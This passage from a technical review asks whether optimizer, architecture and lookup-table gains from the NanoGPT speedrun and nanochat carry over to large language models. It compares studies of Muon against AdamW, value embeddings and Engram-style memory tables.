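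Lion came from an automated search over update rules. It keeps only the sign of each averaged gradient, which saves memory, and its inventors reported that it beat Adam on a wide range of tasks. In the retest it performed about as well as AdamW, though it fell further behind as the models grew.

### Settings that follow a rule

Qiu and colleagues suspected that poor settings in the larger models caused the speedups to shrink. They trained models with the same widths and depths as Wen and colleagues' models, but report higher parameter counts, 190 million to 1.4 billion, probably because they include the vocabulary tables. They tuned AdamW, Muon, SOAP and Shampoo extensively on the smallest model, then used scaling rules to set the learning rate and weight decay for the larger ones.

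The learning rate rule, maximal update parameterization (muP), requires each update to change a layer's output by about the same amount at any width. An AdamW update has entries of roughly equal size. When the layer multiplies them by an input of *n* numbers, the products tend to add up, so the output changes in proportion to *n* and the learning rate must shrink as 1/*n*. Muon's update has singular values of about 1, so it can't stretch any input much, however wide the layer is. Its learning rate should therefore stay the same for square matrices. Going from a width of 512 to 1,536 would mean dividing AdamW's learning rate by three and leaving Muon's unchanged.

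Weight decay also needs a scaling rule. Each step, it shrinks the weights by the fraction *ηλ*, the product of the learning rate and the weight decay coefficient. Qiu and colleagues found that the best value of this product falls roughly as 1/*n* for every optimizer they tested. With AdamW, *η* already falls as 1/*n*, so *λ* can stay fixed, but with Muon *η* stays fixed, so *λ* has to fall instead. Using the same *λ* at every size therefore works for AdamW but gives Muon too much decay as the model grows.

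With both rules, Muon, SOAP and Shampoo were about 1.4 times as efficient as AdamW at every size. With constant settings, their advantage disappeared quickly. When Qiu and colleagues scaled Muon's learning rate and weight decay both as 1/*n*, which works well for AdamW, Muon's speedup at 1.4 billion parameters fell below 1.1. Bad scaling can thus produce a decline much like the one Wen and colleagues reported.

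That doesn't prove it did. Wen and colleagues had fitted Muon's learning rate to its best values in smaller models instead of assuming a 1/*n* rule. They kept its weight decay fixed because one value had worked nearly as well as any other up to 520 million parameters. But they didn't run a full search for Muon at 1.2 billion parameters, so they could have missed a shift in the best settings at that size. Qiu and colleagues tried doubling and halving the learning rate and weight decay in their own large models, and none of these changes helped.

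### Fixing the size of the weights

*Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II* (Wen, Dang and colleagues, 2026), a later paper by some of the same researchers, also points to weight decay. It starts from the fact that modern transformers normalize the signals passing between layers. As a result, doubling every number in a weight matrix often leaves the model's output almost unchanged, and only the matrix's direction matters. How far an update turns the matrix depends on the update's size relative to the weights.

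Weight decay controls this indirectly, by setting the size at which the weights stop growing. In a simplified model of AdamW with a momentum coefficient *β*, each step then turns the matrix by about

√(2*ηλ*(1 − *β*)/(1 + *β*))

radians. With *ηλ* = 0.0004 and *β* = 0.9, this is 0.0065 radians, or 0.37 degrees. The formula implies that doubling *η* and halving *λ* should make no difference to learning. Wen, Dang and colleagues tried this and got nearly identical loss curves, although some of the weight matrices they tracked grew about twice as large.

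Hyperball removes weight decay and directly sets how far each update turns the weight matrix. It rescales every update to a fixed fraction *η* of the matrix's size, applies it, and then rescales the matrix to its original size. It can be added to Adam or Muon, and it makes the best learning rate more stable. Across depths from 4 to 512 layers, the best learning rate varied by a factor of about 1.4 with Hyperball, compared with 3 for AdamW and 4 for ordinary Muon.

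At 1.2 billion parameters, AdamW would have needed 1.2 to 1.3 times as many tokens to match Muon with Hyperball, and about 1.1 times as many to match ordinary Muon. The Hyperball version's advantage grew with longer training. Since the comparison was with ordinary AdamW, some of the gain may come from Hyperball rather than Muon.

On the optimizer track, however, Muon needed 3,325 steps with or without Hyperball, though the loss was slightly lower with Hyperball. Adam gained much more, going from 5,625 steps to 4,875. A contestant working only on Muon would have had little reason to keep Hyperball, which more than doubled its advantage at ten times the model size.

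Wen, Dang and colleagues also compared optimizers on an 8-billion-parameter model trained on 159 billion tokens, where Muon with Hyperball reached a loss 0.04 lower than AdamW. If the loss was around 2.5, that is a 1.6 percent reduction, or roughly a third of the compute by Qiu and colleagues' rule of thumb. The result is evidence against the earlier prediction that Muon would fall behind at about this size, but they chose the settings for both runs by hand and used Muon with Hyperball rather than plain Muon. *Puro-2B* (2026) describes a low-budget model also trained using Muon with Hyperball, so the method has at least one user above 1.2 billion parameters.

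### Larger batches and larger models

*Practical Efficiency of Muon for Pretraining* (Essential AI, 2025) examines how well an optimizer tolerates large batches, a benefit that comparisons at one batch size can miss. A developer can finish training sooner by adding GPUs and processing more text per step, but beyond some batch size the model learns less from each token, so part of the extra hardware is wasted. An optimizer that tolerates large batches lets the developer save the same amount of time with less extra hardware.

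The company trained 500-million-parameter models at 13 batch sizes from 128,000 to 16 million tokens. At each target loss it examined, Muon offered better tradeoffs between training time and number of chips than AdamW. In its billion-parameter models, the ratio of AdamW's token use to Muon's stayed level or rose as batches grew. For example, if AdamW needed 13 billion tokens and Muon 10 billion at a moderate batch size, AdamW would need at least 26 billion at a larger batch size where Muon needed 20 billion.

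Essential AI also found that models of 1, 2 and 4 billion parameters all needed about 2 billion more tokens with AdamW than with Muon to reach a loss of 3.2. This suggests that Muon's benefit doesn't vanish with size. However, a 4-billion-parameter model passes that loss early in a 50-billion-token run, when the ranking of the optimizers can still change. The company took the settings for its two largest models from a search at 1 billion parameters.

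Small runs can make Muon look worse as well as better. *When Does Muon Actually Win?* (2026) compared it with AdamW on two small language models and two image classifiers, starting each pair of runs from the same weights. Muon won every comparison when both optimizers had the same amount of data, but AdamW won on language when both had the same amount of time, because the standard Muon code took up more than half of the training time. This overhead is far smaller in production, where batches are much larger and developers split the work across many GPUs. Muon also depended more on tuning. With one randomly chosen configuration, it was expected to fall 13.7 percent short of the best result, compared with 7.5 percent for AdamW. A study that tries only a few settings per optimizer is therefore likely to underrate Muon.

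NVIDIA's experiments in *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* come closest to production conditions, with batches of 25 million tokens or more. NVIDIA used Moonshot's method of matching the size of Muon's updates to AdamW's and did not tune the optimizers separately. At 30 billion parameters, both models were trained on 3 trillion tokens with the same batch size. The Muon model scored 58.2 on MMLU-Pro, a hard knowledge test, and 82.5 on mathematics, compared with 54.5 and 79.7 for the AdamW model. Their coding scores were equal. At 72 billion parameters, the Muon model was trained with batches twice as large and scored 4.5 points higher on coding but 3.3 lower on mathematics. Muon's lower training loss is more informative than these mixed scores, but NVIDIA does not calculate the corresponding speedup.

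The same experiments found a failure that would have been easy to miss in small models. To save computation, the standard version of SOAP updates its coordinate system only about every ten steps, and it leaves out the newest gradient when it does. This caused oscillations that eventually died down in a 621-million-parameter model trained with large batches, but it made training diverge in an 8-billion-parameter model. NVIDIA fixed the problem by updating the coordinates at every step with the current gradient, and an improved SOAP then did slightly better than Muon. Anyone who had tested only the original version at 8 billion parameters might have wrongly concluded that SOAP's advantage does not transfer.

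### Why the studies disagree

| Study | Largest model | Training tokens | Choice of settings at that size | Result for Muon against AdamW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues, 2025 | 1.2 billion | 193 billion | Formula fitted to smaller models | Speedup of about 1.1 |
| Qiu and colleagues | 1.4 billion | 28 billion | muP and a weight decay rule | Speedup of about 1.4 |
| Essential AI | 4 billion | 50 billion | Search at 1 billion parameters | About 2 billion fewer tokens to reach a loss of 3.2 |
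| Wen, Dang and colleagues, 2026 | 8 billion | 159 billion | By hand | Loss 0.04 lower, with Hyperball |
| *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* | 72 billion (8 billion active) | 1 trillion | Updates matched in size to AdamW's | Lower loss, with twice the batch size |

Training length does not explain the gap between speedups of 1.1 and 1.4. Qiu and colleagues trained on 20 tokens per parameter and Wen and colleagues on up to eight times as many, but Wen and colleagues found that longer training increased the speedup.

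Batch size doesn't explain the disagreement either. Qiu and colleagues used about 0.13 million tokens per batch, and Wen and colleagues used at least 0.4 million. Larger batches favour Muon, so Wen and colleagues should have found the larger speedup. Batch size does help explain why two refinements of AdamW beat Muon in a different benchmark. The most thorough tuning in that benchmark used batches of 0.1 million tokens or fewer. Gradients are noisy at those sizes, so methods that average out the noise do well.

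The most likely cause is therefore the settings, especially weight decay. Scaling weight decay by rule and replacing it with Hyperball both preserved more of Muon's advantage at about the same model size. This is still an inference, because the two groups also used different training data and text lengths. Neither study explains Moonshot's claim, based on models of similar size, that Muon needs only half of AdamW's compute.

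A full search for the best settings at each model size measures how good each optimizer can be, but it soon takes too much compute. Using scaling rules to choose the settings makes larger models feasible, but it tests the rule and the optimizer together, so a bad result may come from either. Giving Muon settings derived from AdamW's takes little enough compute to use on very large models. If Muon still wins, that is fairly convincing evidence that it is better, though the measured advantage may be too small or too large if neither optimizer has its best settings.

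### Whether the gain survives finetuning

All these speedups rest on the assumption that models with equal loss are equally useful. But Li, Gai and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap*, found that with enough pretraining data, models pretrained with AdamW did better after finetuning than models pretrained with Muon. Larger models reached this point at fewer tokens per parameter.

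To explain their results, Li and colleagues treat finetuning as a disturbance to the model's output scores. A prediction survives if the correct token's score exceeds the others by a large margin relative to the spread of the wrong tokens' scores. Muon had the larger ratio of margin to spread after short pretraining, and AdamW had the larger ratio after long pretraining. Li and colleagues also proved a similar trend for one update of a simple linear memory, and simulations of longer training showed the same trend.

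*The Ephemeral Cost of Switching Optimizers Across LLM Training Stages* (2026) found no such reversal in models of 1.2 billion parameters. At eight times the Chinchilla ratio, the model pretrained and finetuned with Muon scored 33.8 on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, compared with 27.8 for the one that used AdamW throughout. When both were finetuned with AdamW, the Muon-pretrained model still led, by 30.8 to 27.8. It also led on two programming tests. The reversal may begin later at this size or depend on the finetuning task. If it begins earlier in larger models, as Li and colleagues found, comparing pretraining losses would overstate Muon's value for the largest ones.

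### What remains untested above a billion parameters

Kimi K2 used about 2,000 times as much compute as the largest run in Wen and colleagues' 2025 study, and about 400 times as much as the 8-billion-parameter Hyperball run. No comparison in the table above 1.4 billion parameters includes a full, separate hyperparameter search for each optimizer. The most carefully tuned studies also used dense models, while the production models known to use Muon have mixture-of-experts layers, whose rarely used experts may need different settings.

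Controlled comparisons of optimizers are hard to run on large models mainly because they take so much compute. Essential AI trained a 3.7-billion-parameter model on 160 billion tokens in 100 hours on 128 TPU chips. Trying eight learning rates with eight weight decays at that size would take about 820,000 chip-hours for one optimizer. Larger comparisons will therefore have to rely on rules for scaling up settings from small models, and these rules are uncertain when the models differ greatly in size. Qiu and colleagues warn that one such rule, muP, may need a correction when width changes by more than a factor of 10, because a larger study with Adam found that muP can set the learning rate much too high. Kimi K2 exceeds that factor, at 14 times the width of the model on which Qiu and colleagues tuned their settings.

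## Which architecture changes from the speedruns appear in large models

Architecture changes contributed more to the NanoGPT speedrun's progress than changes to any other part of the system, but none has clearly spread from the speedrun to large models as Muon did. Many of them are common in large models, but large models used them first. Among the changes that contestants invented or first showed to be useful, only value embeddings closely resemble a feature of a well-known family of released models, and it is unclear whether the speedrun influenced that feature.

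| Change | What it does | In the speedrun since | Best evidence in larger models |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Large models had it first* | | | |
| Rotary embeddings | Encode position by rotating queries and keys | June 2024 | Llama 2, 70 billion parameters |
| Squared ReLU | Sets negative values to zero and squares the rest | October 2024 | Nemotron-4, 340 billion |
| Query-key normalization | Rescales queries and keys to a standard size | October 2024 | A 22-billion vision model; a gain at 3 billion |
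| Logit soft-capping | Limits the model's output scores | November 2024 | Gemma 2, 27 billion |
| Short and long windows | Restrict most layers to recent tokens | Early 2025 | Gemma 2, 27 billion |
| Attention gates | Let an attention head turn down its output | 2025 | Qwen3-Next, 80 billion |
| Multi-token prediction | Trains the model to predict several tokens ahead | By early 2026 | DeepSeek-V3, 671 billion |
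| *Proved in the speedrun, with a relative in a released model* | | | |
| Value embeddings | Add a learned vector for each token inside attention | December 2024 | Lower loss at 780 million; related tables in Gemma 3n and Gemma 4 |
| *No known use in a large model* | | | |
| Value residuals | Reuse the first layer's values in later layers | November 2024 | Within the noise at 1.2 billion |
| Embedding shortcut | Feeds the input embedding into every layer | November 2024 | Lower loss in nanochat |
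| U-net-style skips | Connect early layers directly to late ones | November 2024 | The 350-million-parameter track |
| Smear and backout | Mix in the previous token; subtract mid-network signals at the end | 2025 | In nanochat by March 2026 |
| Paired-head attention | Lets two heads search each other's keys | By January 2026 | None above 124 million |

### Controlled tests at 1.2 and 3 billion parameters

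Zhao, Lu and colleagues at Tencent (2026) tested several of these changes, or close variants, in *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B*. They trained a standard transformer and 19 modified versions, each with 1.2 billion parameters, on the same 23 billion tokens with the same settings, and scored each model by its average on 12 tests. Three baseline runs averaged 0.4829, with a standard deviation of 0.0021. After correcting for 19 comparisons, only two modifications clearly beat the baseline. Neither came from the speedrun, and one became unstable at 3 billion parameters with all three seeds.

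Query-key normalization raised the score by 0.005 at 1.2 billion parameters and by 0.014 at 3 billion. Squared ReLU raised it by 0.005 and 0.009 at the same sizes. At the smaller size, value residuals and soft-capping of attention scores each raised it by 0.002. An attention gate combined with query-key normalization raised it by 0.003, less than the normalization alone. The last three results are within the noise.

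The 3-billion-parameter results probably overstate the gains from these changes. All seven promising designs that finished training at that size beat the baseline by at least 0.009, including two that were within the noise at 1.2 billion. There was only one baseline run at 3 billion, and it may have come out low by chance.

A score within the noise also doesn't rule out a small speedup. Going from 1.2 to 3 billion parameters on the same number of tokens takes about 2.5 times as much compute, and it raised the baseline's score by 0.016. At that rate, a 1.1-fold speedup would add about 0.002, or roughly one standard deviation, so value residuals could have given a 1.1-fold speedup or none at all. The shared settings may also have hidden some gains.

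### Changes that large models had first

Rotary embeddings replaced GPT-2's table of position vectors in the speedrun in June 2024. They rotate each query and key by an angle proportional to the token's position, so the product of the two depends on the distance between the tokens. Meta had already used them in the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2.

Query-key normalization goes back to a 2020 paper, and Google used it in a 22-billion-parameter vision model in 2023. It keeps attention scores from growing out of control, which happened in Moonshot's 53-billion-parameter test run, so its benefit should grow with scale. The results from Zhao and colleagues suggest that it does, though the baseline is doubtful.

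Squared ReLU came from an automated architecture search at Google, and NVIDIA used it in Nemotron-4 before it appeared in the speedrun. Many large models instead use SwiGLU, the baseline in the Tencent tests.

Logit soft-capping, which contestants copied from Gemma 2, replaces each output score *z* with *c* · tanh(*z*/*c*). With nanochat's limit of *c* = 15, a score of 10 becomes 8.7 and a score of 30 becomes 14.5. The Tencent tests capped attention scores instead, so they don't show whether capping output scores helps.

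According to *modded nanogpt*, contestants also followed Gemma 2 in mixing short and long attention windows. In most layers, each token can attend only to a limited number of recent tokens, while in a few layers it can attend further back. Karpathy's nanochat repeats a pattern of three layers with a window of 1,024 tokens and one with the full 2,048. A token attends to about 1,024 tokens on average in a full-window layer, since tokens near the start have few before them, and to 768 in a short-window layer. The pattern therefore reduces the number of comparisons between tokens by about 19 percent.

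This saving grows with the length of the text. At 131,072 tokens, the same three-to-one pattern with 1,024-token short windows would avoid about 74 percent of the comparisons. Neither greater depth nor longer training reduces the saving, because it comes from skipping arithmetic. However, the model may get worse at using distant text. Speedruns can't measure that, because their texts are short and their scores are averages over all tokens. Google's decision to release a 27-billion-parameter model with this design is better evidence about that risk.

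Speedrunners and large-model developers seem to have discovered attention gates independently. Because a head's attention weights add up to 1, a head with nothing useful to contribute still has to output something. Such heads often put most of their weight on the first token. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* describes the speedrun's version, in which a small gate computes a factor between 0 and 1 from the first 12 numbers of the token's internal representation and multiplies the head's output by it.

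Contestants added this gate between July and October 2025. Alibaba's Qwen team had published its own gate that May, after testing it on a 15-billion-parameter model, and later used it in Qwen3-Next. The large-scale evidence therefore predates the speedrun's and doesn't depend on it. It isn't clear that larger models need a gate any less, but the measured benefit varies a lot. In experiments for *QGate*, an independent project, a related gate helped a plain 124-million-parameter model a good deal, helped only slightly at a billion parameters, and made a speedrun recipe worse. The billion-parameter result is weak evidence because it is unclear from the project's records whether the gate learned anything in that run. The gate may have failed on the speedrun recipe because other changes in the recipe had already fixed the same problem.

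Multi-token prediction reached the speedrun last, although DeepSeek-V3 had used a variant of it in 2024. The model predicts several upcoming tokens at each position, and the errors on the later ones are added to the training loss. Aynetdinov and Akbik (2025), in *Pre-Training Curriculum for Multi-Token Prediction in Language Models*, cite earlier findings that it helps large models most and that small ones struggle with it. A first attempt at 124 million parameters might well have led researchers to drop the idea. Chugh, in *multi token prediction training objective self speculative decoding*, explains that the extra predictions also speed up the finished model, because it can draft several tokens and then check them together. This speedup doesn't count in a contest that scores only training.

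### Value embeddings

Attention uses a third vector besides the query and the key. Once the scores have determined how much weight each earlier token gets, the head adds up those tokens' *values*, with each value multiplied by its weight. In a standard transformer, the value for the token at position *s* is

*v*ₛ = *W* · *x*ₛ

Here *W* is a learned matrix and *x*ₛ is the normalized residual stream. The residual stream starts as the token's embedding, and each layer adds its output to it. By the late layers, *x*ₛ contains a lot of information about the surrounding text, and the token's own identity is a small part of the sum.

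Value residuals restore some of that identity by mixing in the first layer's value for the same token. The first layer's input is just the normalized embedding, so this value depends only on which token it is. *Value Residual Learning* (2024) introduced the method and tested it on models of 82 to 468 million parameters. The largest model matched an ordinary transformer's loss with 20.3 percent fewer tokens, a speedup of about 1.25 times if each step takes the same time. Speedrun contestants used a version of the method in November 2024, within weeks of the paper, and *modded nanogpt* credits the paper. RWKV-7, an open family of non-transformer language models, also uses value residuals in its 2025 release, which has models of up to 2.9 billion parameters.

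In December 2024 contestants went a step further and gave attention its own tables of token vectors:

*v*ₛ = *λ*₁ · *W* · *x*ₛ + *λ*₂ · *E*[token at *s*]

*E* is a table with one learned row for each token in the vocabulary, and *λ*₁ and *λ*₂ are learned weights. Looking up a row takes almost no arithmetic, so the table adds many parameters with little extra computation. In *modded nanogpt value embeddings*, snimu (2025) also beat the record on the 350-million-parameter track by adding more tables, though the entry was not yet official.

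He, Liu and colleagues (2026) looked into why this works in *Do Value Vectors in Deep Layers Need Context from the Residual Stream?* They trained 12-layer models of 135 million parameters with 1.5 × 10^18 FLOP, about the speedrun's compute. The standard model's loss was 0.854 bits per byte. When the last four layers computed their values from the token's embedding alone, the loss fell to 0.845. Adding the ordinary context-dependent values back did not lower it further. Using the first layer's values in all 12 layers raised the loss to 0.872.

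The benefit therefore comes from the late layers, which gives some reason to expect it in deeper models. Each layer adds two terms to the residual stream, so the embedding is one of 25 terms in the final stream of a 12-layer transformer and one of 121 in a 60-layer transformer. But larger models are also wider, which gives them more room to preserve a token's identity without this change.

He and colleagues then trained 24-layer models of 780 million parameters with 26 times as much compute. Values computed from the embedding alone lowered the loss by only 0.003, compared with 0.009 in the small model. Giving each of the last eight layers its own lookup table of values, a design they call Bank of Values, lowered the loss by 0.008, from 0.722 to 0.714. They suggest that the tables did better partly because they take less computation, so the model processes more tokens for the same compute.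 But that saves only about 2.5 percent per token, which seems too little to explain most of the difference. Being able to learn each token's value separately probably matters more.

Bank of Values reached about the same loss as the speedrun's version, which adds the table to the ordinary values, but the speedrun's version did worse on some tests. The longest comparison included only Bank of Values and a standard model, each trained on 100 billion tokens, or nearly 130 per parameter. Bank of Values still had the lower loss and scored higher on 16 of 21 tests. The benefit of token-specific values seems to last through fairly long training, at least in models with fewer than a billion parameters.

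Like the input embeddings, these tables make up a smaller share of a larger model. They account for 53 percent of the parameters in nanochat's 12-layer version, which has 286 million according to *d16 optimized 537m seed7*. *nanochat d24* puts the tables of the 24-layer version at about 604 million parameters, or 44 percent of the 1.38 billion that *DecoderStack d24* reports for that architecture. A 60-layer model with Kimi K2's width and vocabulary, and tables in every other layer, would need about 34 billion parameters for them, which would take a lot of memory but make up only 3 percent of a trillion-parameter total.

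Bank of Values can save memory in a trained model, because the model can look up the values of earlier tokens again instead of storing them. This saves memory only when the text has more tokens than the vocabulary, which is 32,768 tokens for nanochat and about 160,000 for Kimi K2.

Google's Gemma models contain the closest thing to value embeddings in a released product. *MoME* (2026) notes that Gemma 3n's per-layer embeddings add a vector for each token at each layer's input, while value embeddings go into attention's values. Raschka, in *Recent Developments in LLM Architectures*, describes the same per-layer embeddings in Gemma 4's two smallest models, E2B and E4B. Gemma 3n came out in 2025, after the speedrun's December 2024 record, but Google may have developed the design independently. The designs also differ enough that Gemma's success wouldn't prove much about the speedrun's version.

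The speedrun's influence on academic research is easier to trace. A paper by He and colleagues cites the contest repository and builds its experiments on nanochat. *MoVE* (2026) gives each token several value vectors and lets every attention head mix them differently. *Memory Attention* (2026) builds values from a token table and the keys, with no separate value matrix. These are research designs so far, and they don't show that any production model has adopted the ideas.

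### Changes with no known use at scale

U-net-style skip connections save the residual stream at several points in the first half of the network and add it back, with learned weights, in the second half. This gives late layers direct access to what early layers computed and gives the gradient a shorter path back. *modded nanogpt lambdas* (snimu, 2025) describes three such connections in the 350-million-parameter track.

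The skip probably helps most at the start of training, before the middle layers do anything useful. A later speedrun change fits that explanation. The skip and the main path originally had equal starting weights. According to *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*, starting the skip at 0.18 instead made early training worse but the final model better, apparently because the network learned to make more use of its depth. If strong skips hurt the final model even in a two-minute run, a run of several months may gain little from them. We can't infer the effect on such long runs from the gain in Slowrun, which uses only 100 million distinct tokens.

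Large developers have tried other ways of connecting distant layers. Moonshot published Attention Residuals in 2026, and DeepSeek developed mHC, a form of hyper-connections, which replace the single residual stream with several parallel ones. This line of research didn't come from the speedrun. The papers on hyper-connections and on DenseFormer, which averages the outputs of all earlier layers, both appeared before contestants added their U-net skips in November 2024. The research also doesn't offer much support for the speedrun's version. In tests by Zhao and colleagues at 1.2 billion parameters, DenseFormer made no detectable difference, while hyper-connections and Attention Residuals lowered the score by 0.020 and 0.061 respectively. Zhao and colleagues had to write their own versions of hyper-connections and Attention Residuals, and their hyper-connections left out part of the original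 design, so the lower scores may be due more to those versions than to the ideas.

Smear and backout use little computation to do jobs that the network would otherwise have to learn. Smear adds a little of the previous token's embedding to the current one, about 7 percent in the speedrun's trained model, so that no attention head has to fetch the previous token. Freeing a head helps a small model, which has few, but should matter less in a large model with thousands. The basic idea did not begin with the speedrun, since RWKV models have long mixed neighbouring tokens in a similar way.

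Backout saves a copy of the residual stream partway through the network and subtracts a learned fraction of it just before the output. In the speedrun, the copy was saved after two-thirds of the layers, and the fraction settled at about half. The subtraction helps because the stream has to supply information to later layers and also determine the final prediction, and some of what early layers write is useful to later layers but interferes with the prediction. This conflict exists at any model size, but a deeper network has more late layers that could learn to cancel the unwanted part without Backout.

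Paired-head attention is the change in the table that most clearly originated in the speedruns. It joins two neighbouring heads so that each can also attend to the other's keys. Contestants use it in only some layers. No published test shows whether it works in a larger model.

### What nanochat kept and dropped

Nanochat's 24-layer model is a larger test of many of these ideas. Training it takes 5.84 billion tokens and about 26 times the speedrun's compute. The January 2026 version, which Karpathy describes in *Beating GPT-2 for <<$100*, had rotary embeddings, squared ReLU, query-key normalization, logit soft-capping, short and long attention windows, value embeddings and the embedding shortcut. The attention windows saved compute with no loss of quality.

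He gives the clearest figures for the embedding shortcut, which replaces the residual stream *x* at every layer with *λ*₁*x* + *λ*₂*x*₀, where *x*₀ is the normalized input embedding. The shortcut lowered the loss by 0.003 to 0.01 bits per byte at every model size he tried, or 0.4 to 1.3 percent of nanochat's loss. By Qiu and colleagues' rule of thumb, this reduction would be worth very roughly 8 to 27 percent of the compute.

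An idea can transfer to larger models even when its settings don't. The shortcut worked at every size, but its weights needed their own tuning. Karpathy found the optimizer setting that suited these weights in a 20-layer model and concluded that small-scale tuning doesn't transfer.

Nanochat's development log, which Wang (2026) partly summarizes in *Nanochat*, also records ideas that failed. Value embeddings gave some of the biggest gains, and every attempt to shrink their tables hurt performance. Orthogonal starting weights didn't help. Blocking attention between documents packed into the same sequence didn't help either, although the speedrun and many large models do this.

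Some of the rejections didn't last. McCormick (2026) later revisited separating the documents, using an attention routine that handles texts of varying length efficiently, and cut the 24-layer model's training time by 1.8 percent. Karpathy's earlier result may have been correct about the loss but missed the gain in speed. *nanochat d24* lists smear and backout as unused in the official 24-layer model, but Wang found both active in the code by March 2026. Anyone relying on the earlier version would have counted them among the speedrun tricks that fail at larger scale.

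Karpathy warns that it is nearly impossible to rule an idea out, and that he gave each one a medium amount of effort at most. He published his failures, but companies that train large models rarely do. If one of them had tried paired-head attention in a 100-billion-parameter model and it had failed, outsiders would probably never know.

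## Gains that depend on lookup tables, contest rules or hardware

Some speedrun gains come from giving a small model information that it has no time to learn. An n-gram is a run of *n* tokens, and an n-gram table records how often each token followed each run in a body of text. If "the United States of" occurs 1,000 times and "America" follows 990 times, the table gives "America" a probability of 0.99 without a neural network. The 6.7-second NanoGPT time from late October 2026 reportedly came from retrieval-augmented n-gram hints, which supply such predictions to the model.

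### What n-gram counts add to a short run

A program can combine counts with a model in two ways. The older way is to average the two predictions, which Paudel and Sheshappanavar (2026), in *Parameter Golf*, write as

*P* = *λ* · *P*(model) + (1 − *λ*) · *P*(counts)

The other method is to look up what usually comes next and give it to the model as an extra input, so the model can learn when to rely on it.

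Either should help most when training is very short. In 6.7 seconds, eight H100s at their peak 16-bit speed could train a 124-million-parameter model on only about 70 million tokens. A phrase that occurs once in a billion tokens would probably not appear among them. Counting takes a few operations per token, compared with about 740 million for training, so a table can cover far more text than the network processes.

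Counting and looking up also need no matrix multiplication, so the CPU can do both. In training, all the text is known in advance, so the CPU can fetch the hints for the next batch while the GPUs work on the current one. If contestants build the table before the clock starts, building it adds nothing to the measured time. The significance of such a record therefore depends partly on which preparations the rules count.

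This gain may be an artifact of small-scale training. The phrase that never appears in a seconds-long run would occur about 15,500 times in Kimi K2's training text, and a trillion-parameter model has room to store it. *Parameter Golf: Six Weeks to Build the Best LLM*, a contestant's account, adds that a well-trained model already assigns high probability to the tokens that n-gram counts predict well, so the counts help only where their errors differ from the model's.

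The reply is that a network still has to use weights and layers to store and recall the phrases it learns, and a table might do the same job with much less arithmetic. Paudel and Sheshappanavar also cite Infini-gram, a 2024 system with counts from trillions of tokens, as evidence that n-grams still help alongside frontier models. The best evidence for this reply comes from a learned table, which stores vectors instead of counts.

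### Hashed bigrams and Engram

The speedrun's 62nd record added hashed bigram embeddings, which give each pair of neighbouring tokens a learned vector. A vocabulary of 50,304 tokens has about 2.5 billion possible pairs, so storing a separate vector of 768 numbers for each would take nearly 2 trillion parameters. Instead, a hash function assigns each pair to a row of a much smaller table. Unrelated pairs sometimes share a row, but most possible pairs are rare or never occur.

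The record cut training time by about 5 percent, a gain large enough to make ClassicLarry (2026) check whether the model was seeing the tokens it had to predict. The check replaced the training text with random numbers, since a leak could have lowered the loss even on random data. The loss stayed around 10.8 throughout, which is what a model gets by guessing evenly among 50,304 tokens.

The idea drew on Engram, a lookup memory that DeepSeek and Peking University released the same month, but METR (2026) counts the record among the speedrun's inventions. Engram's large-scale results therefore can't show that a speedrun discovery transferred, though they test whether this kind of table is useful only to small models.

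*Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (Cheng, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes the design of Engram. Engram first merges tokens that differ only in details such as capitalization, which shrinks a 128,000-token vocabulary by 23 percent. It then hashes the last two tokens and the last three, using eight hash functions for each. Every hash function has its own table, so two phrases that collide in one table will usually map to different rows in the others. Engram joins the retrieved rows into a memory vector *e*.

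Since *e* depends only on the last few tokens, it may be wrong for the context. Engram computes a key *k* and a value *v* from *e*, and compares the key with the model's current internal state *h*:

*α* = sigmoid(*h* · *k*/√*d*)

Here *h* and *k* are normalized vectors, and *d* is the number of entries in each. The sigmoid function turns the result into *α*, a number between 0 and 1. The model then makes a small further adjustment to *αv* and adds it to the residual stream. If the retrieved phrase doesn't fit the context, *α* is close to 0 and the memory has little effect.

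To test Engram fairly, Cheng and colleagues moved parameters from the experts of a mixture-of-experts model to the table. Each model below uses 3.8 billion parameters per token and was trained on the same 262 billion tokens, with about 6,000 times the speedrun's compute.

| | No table | Engram, same total size | Engram, larger table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total parameters | 26.7 billion | 26.7 billion | 39.5 billion |
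| Parameters in the table | 0 | 5.7 billion | 18.5 billion |
| Validation loss | 1.634 | 1.622 | 1.610 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 57.4 | 60.4 | 60.6 |
| BBH (varied reasoning) | 50.9 | 55.9 | 57.5 |
| HumanEval (short programs) | 37.8 | 40.8 | 38.4 |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 28.3 | 30.7 | 30.6 |

The equal-sized Engram model reached the other model's final loss after about 46,000 steps instead of 50,000, a modest speedup of roughly 1.09 times. The test scores suggest that this understates the benefit. At equal loss and after the same extra training on long texts, the Engram model scored 97.0 on a test of finding several facts in a long document, compared with 84.2 for the model without the table. Cheng and colleagues attribute this to the table handling short phrases, which leaves more of the attention layers free for distant text.

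The Engram paper also gives evidence of what the table replaces. It cites an earlier analysis in which a model reading "Diana, Princess of Wales" took about six layers to get from the country to the person. With Engram, the internal state at layer 5 most resembled the state at about layer 12 of the model without it. Switching off the trained table cut scores on factual questions to between 29 and 44 percent of their original level, while reading comprehension kept 81 to 93 percent. The model had been using the table for facts, though some of the drop may come from running the network without a table it was trained to use.

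The saving in GPU memory could matter as much as the improvement in loss. Engram needs only the tokens to choose table rows, whereas a mixture-of-experts router needs the model's internal state to choose an expert. The computer can therefore keep the table in CPU memory and fetch the right rows while the GPU computes the previous layer. With a 100-billion-parameter table stored this way, text generation slowed by 1.9 percent on a 4-billion-parameter model and 2.8 percent on an 8-billion-parameter one. The speedrun doesn't measure this benefit, because its table fits on the GPU and only training counts.

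If lookup tables merely supply what a large model would eventually learn, the gain should shrink with more training and larger models. Engram lowered the loss by 0.014 in a model of about 10 billion parameters and by 0.012 in a 27-billion-parameter model with ten times the compute. The larger table's advantage was still growing at the end of training. Both results are evidence against a temporary gain, but 262 billion training tokens is only a sixtieth of what Kimi K2 used. A decisive test would train equal-sized models with and without the table on several trillion tokens and see whether the gap closes. It should also measure common and rare phrases separately, because a model without the table is most likely to catch up on the common ones.

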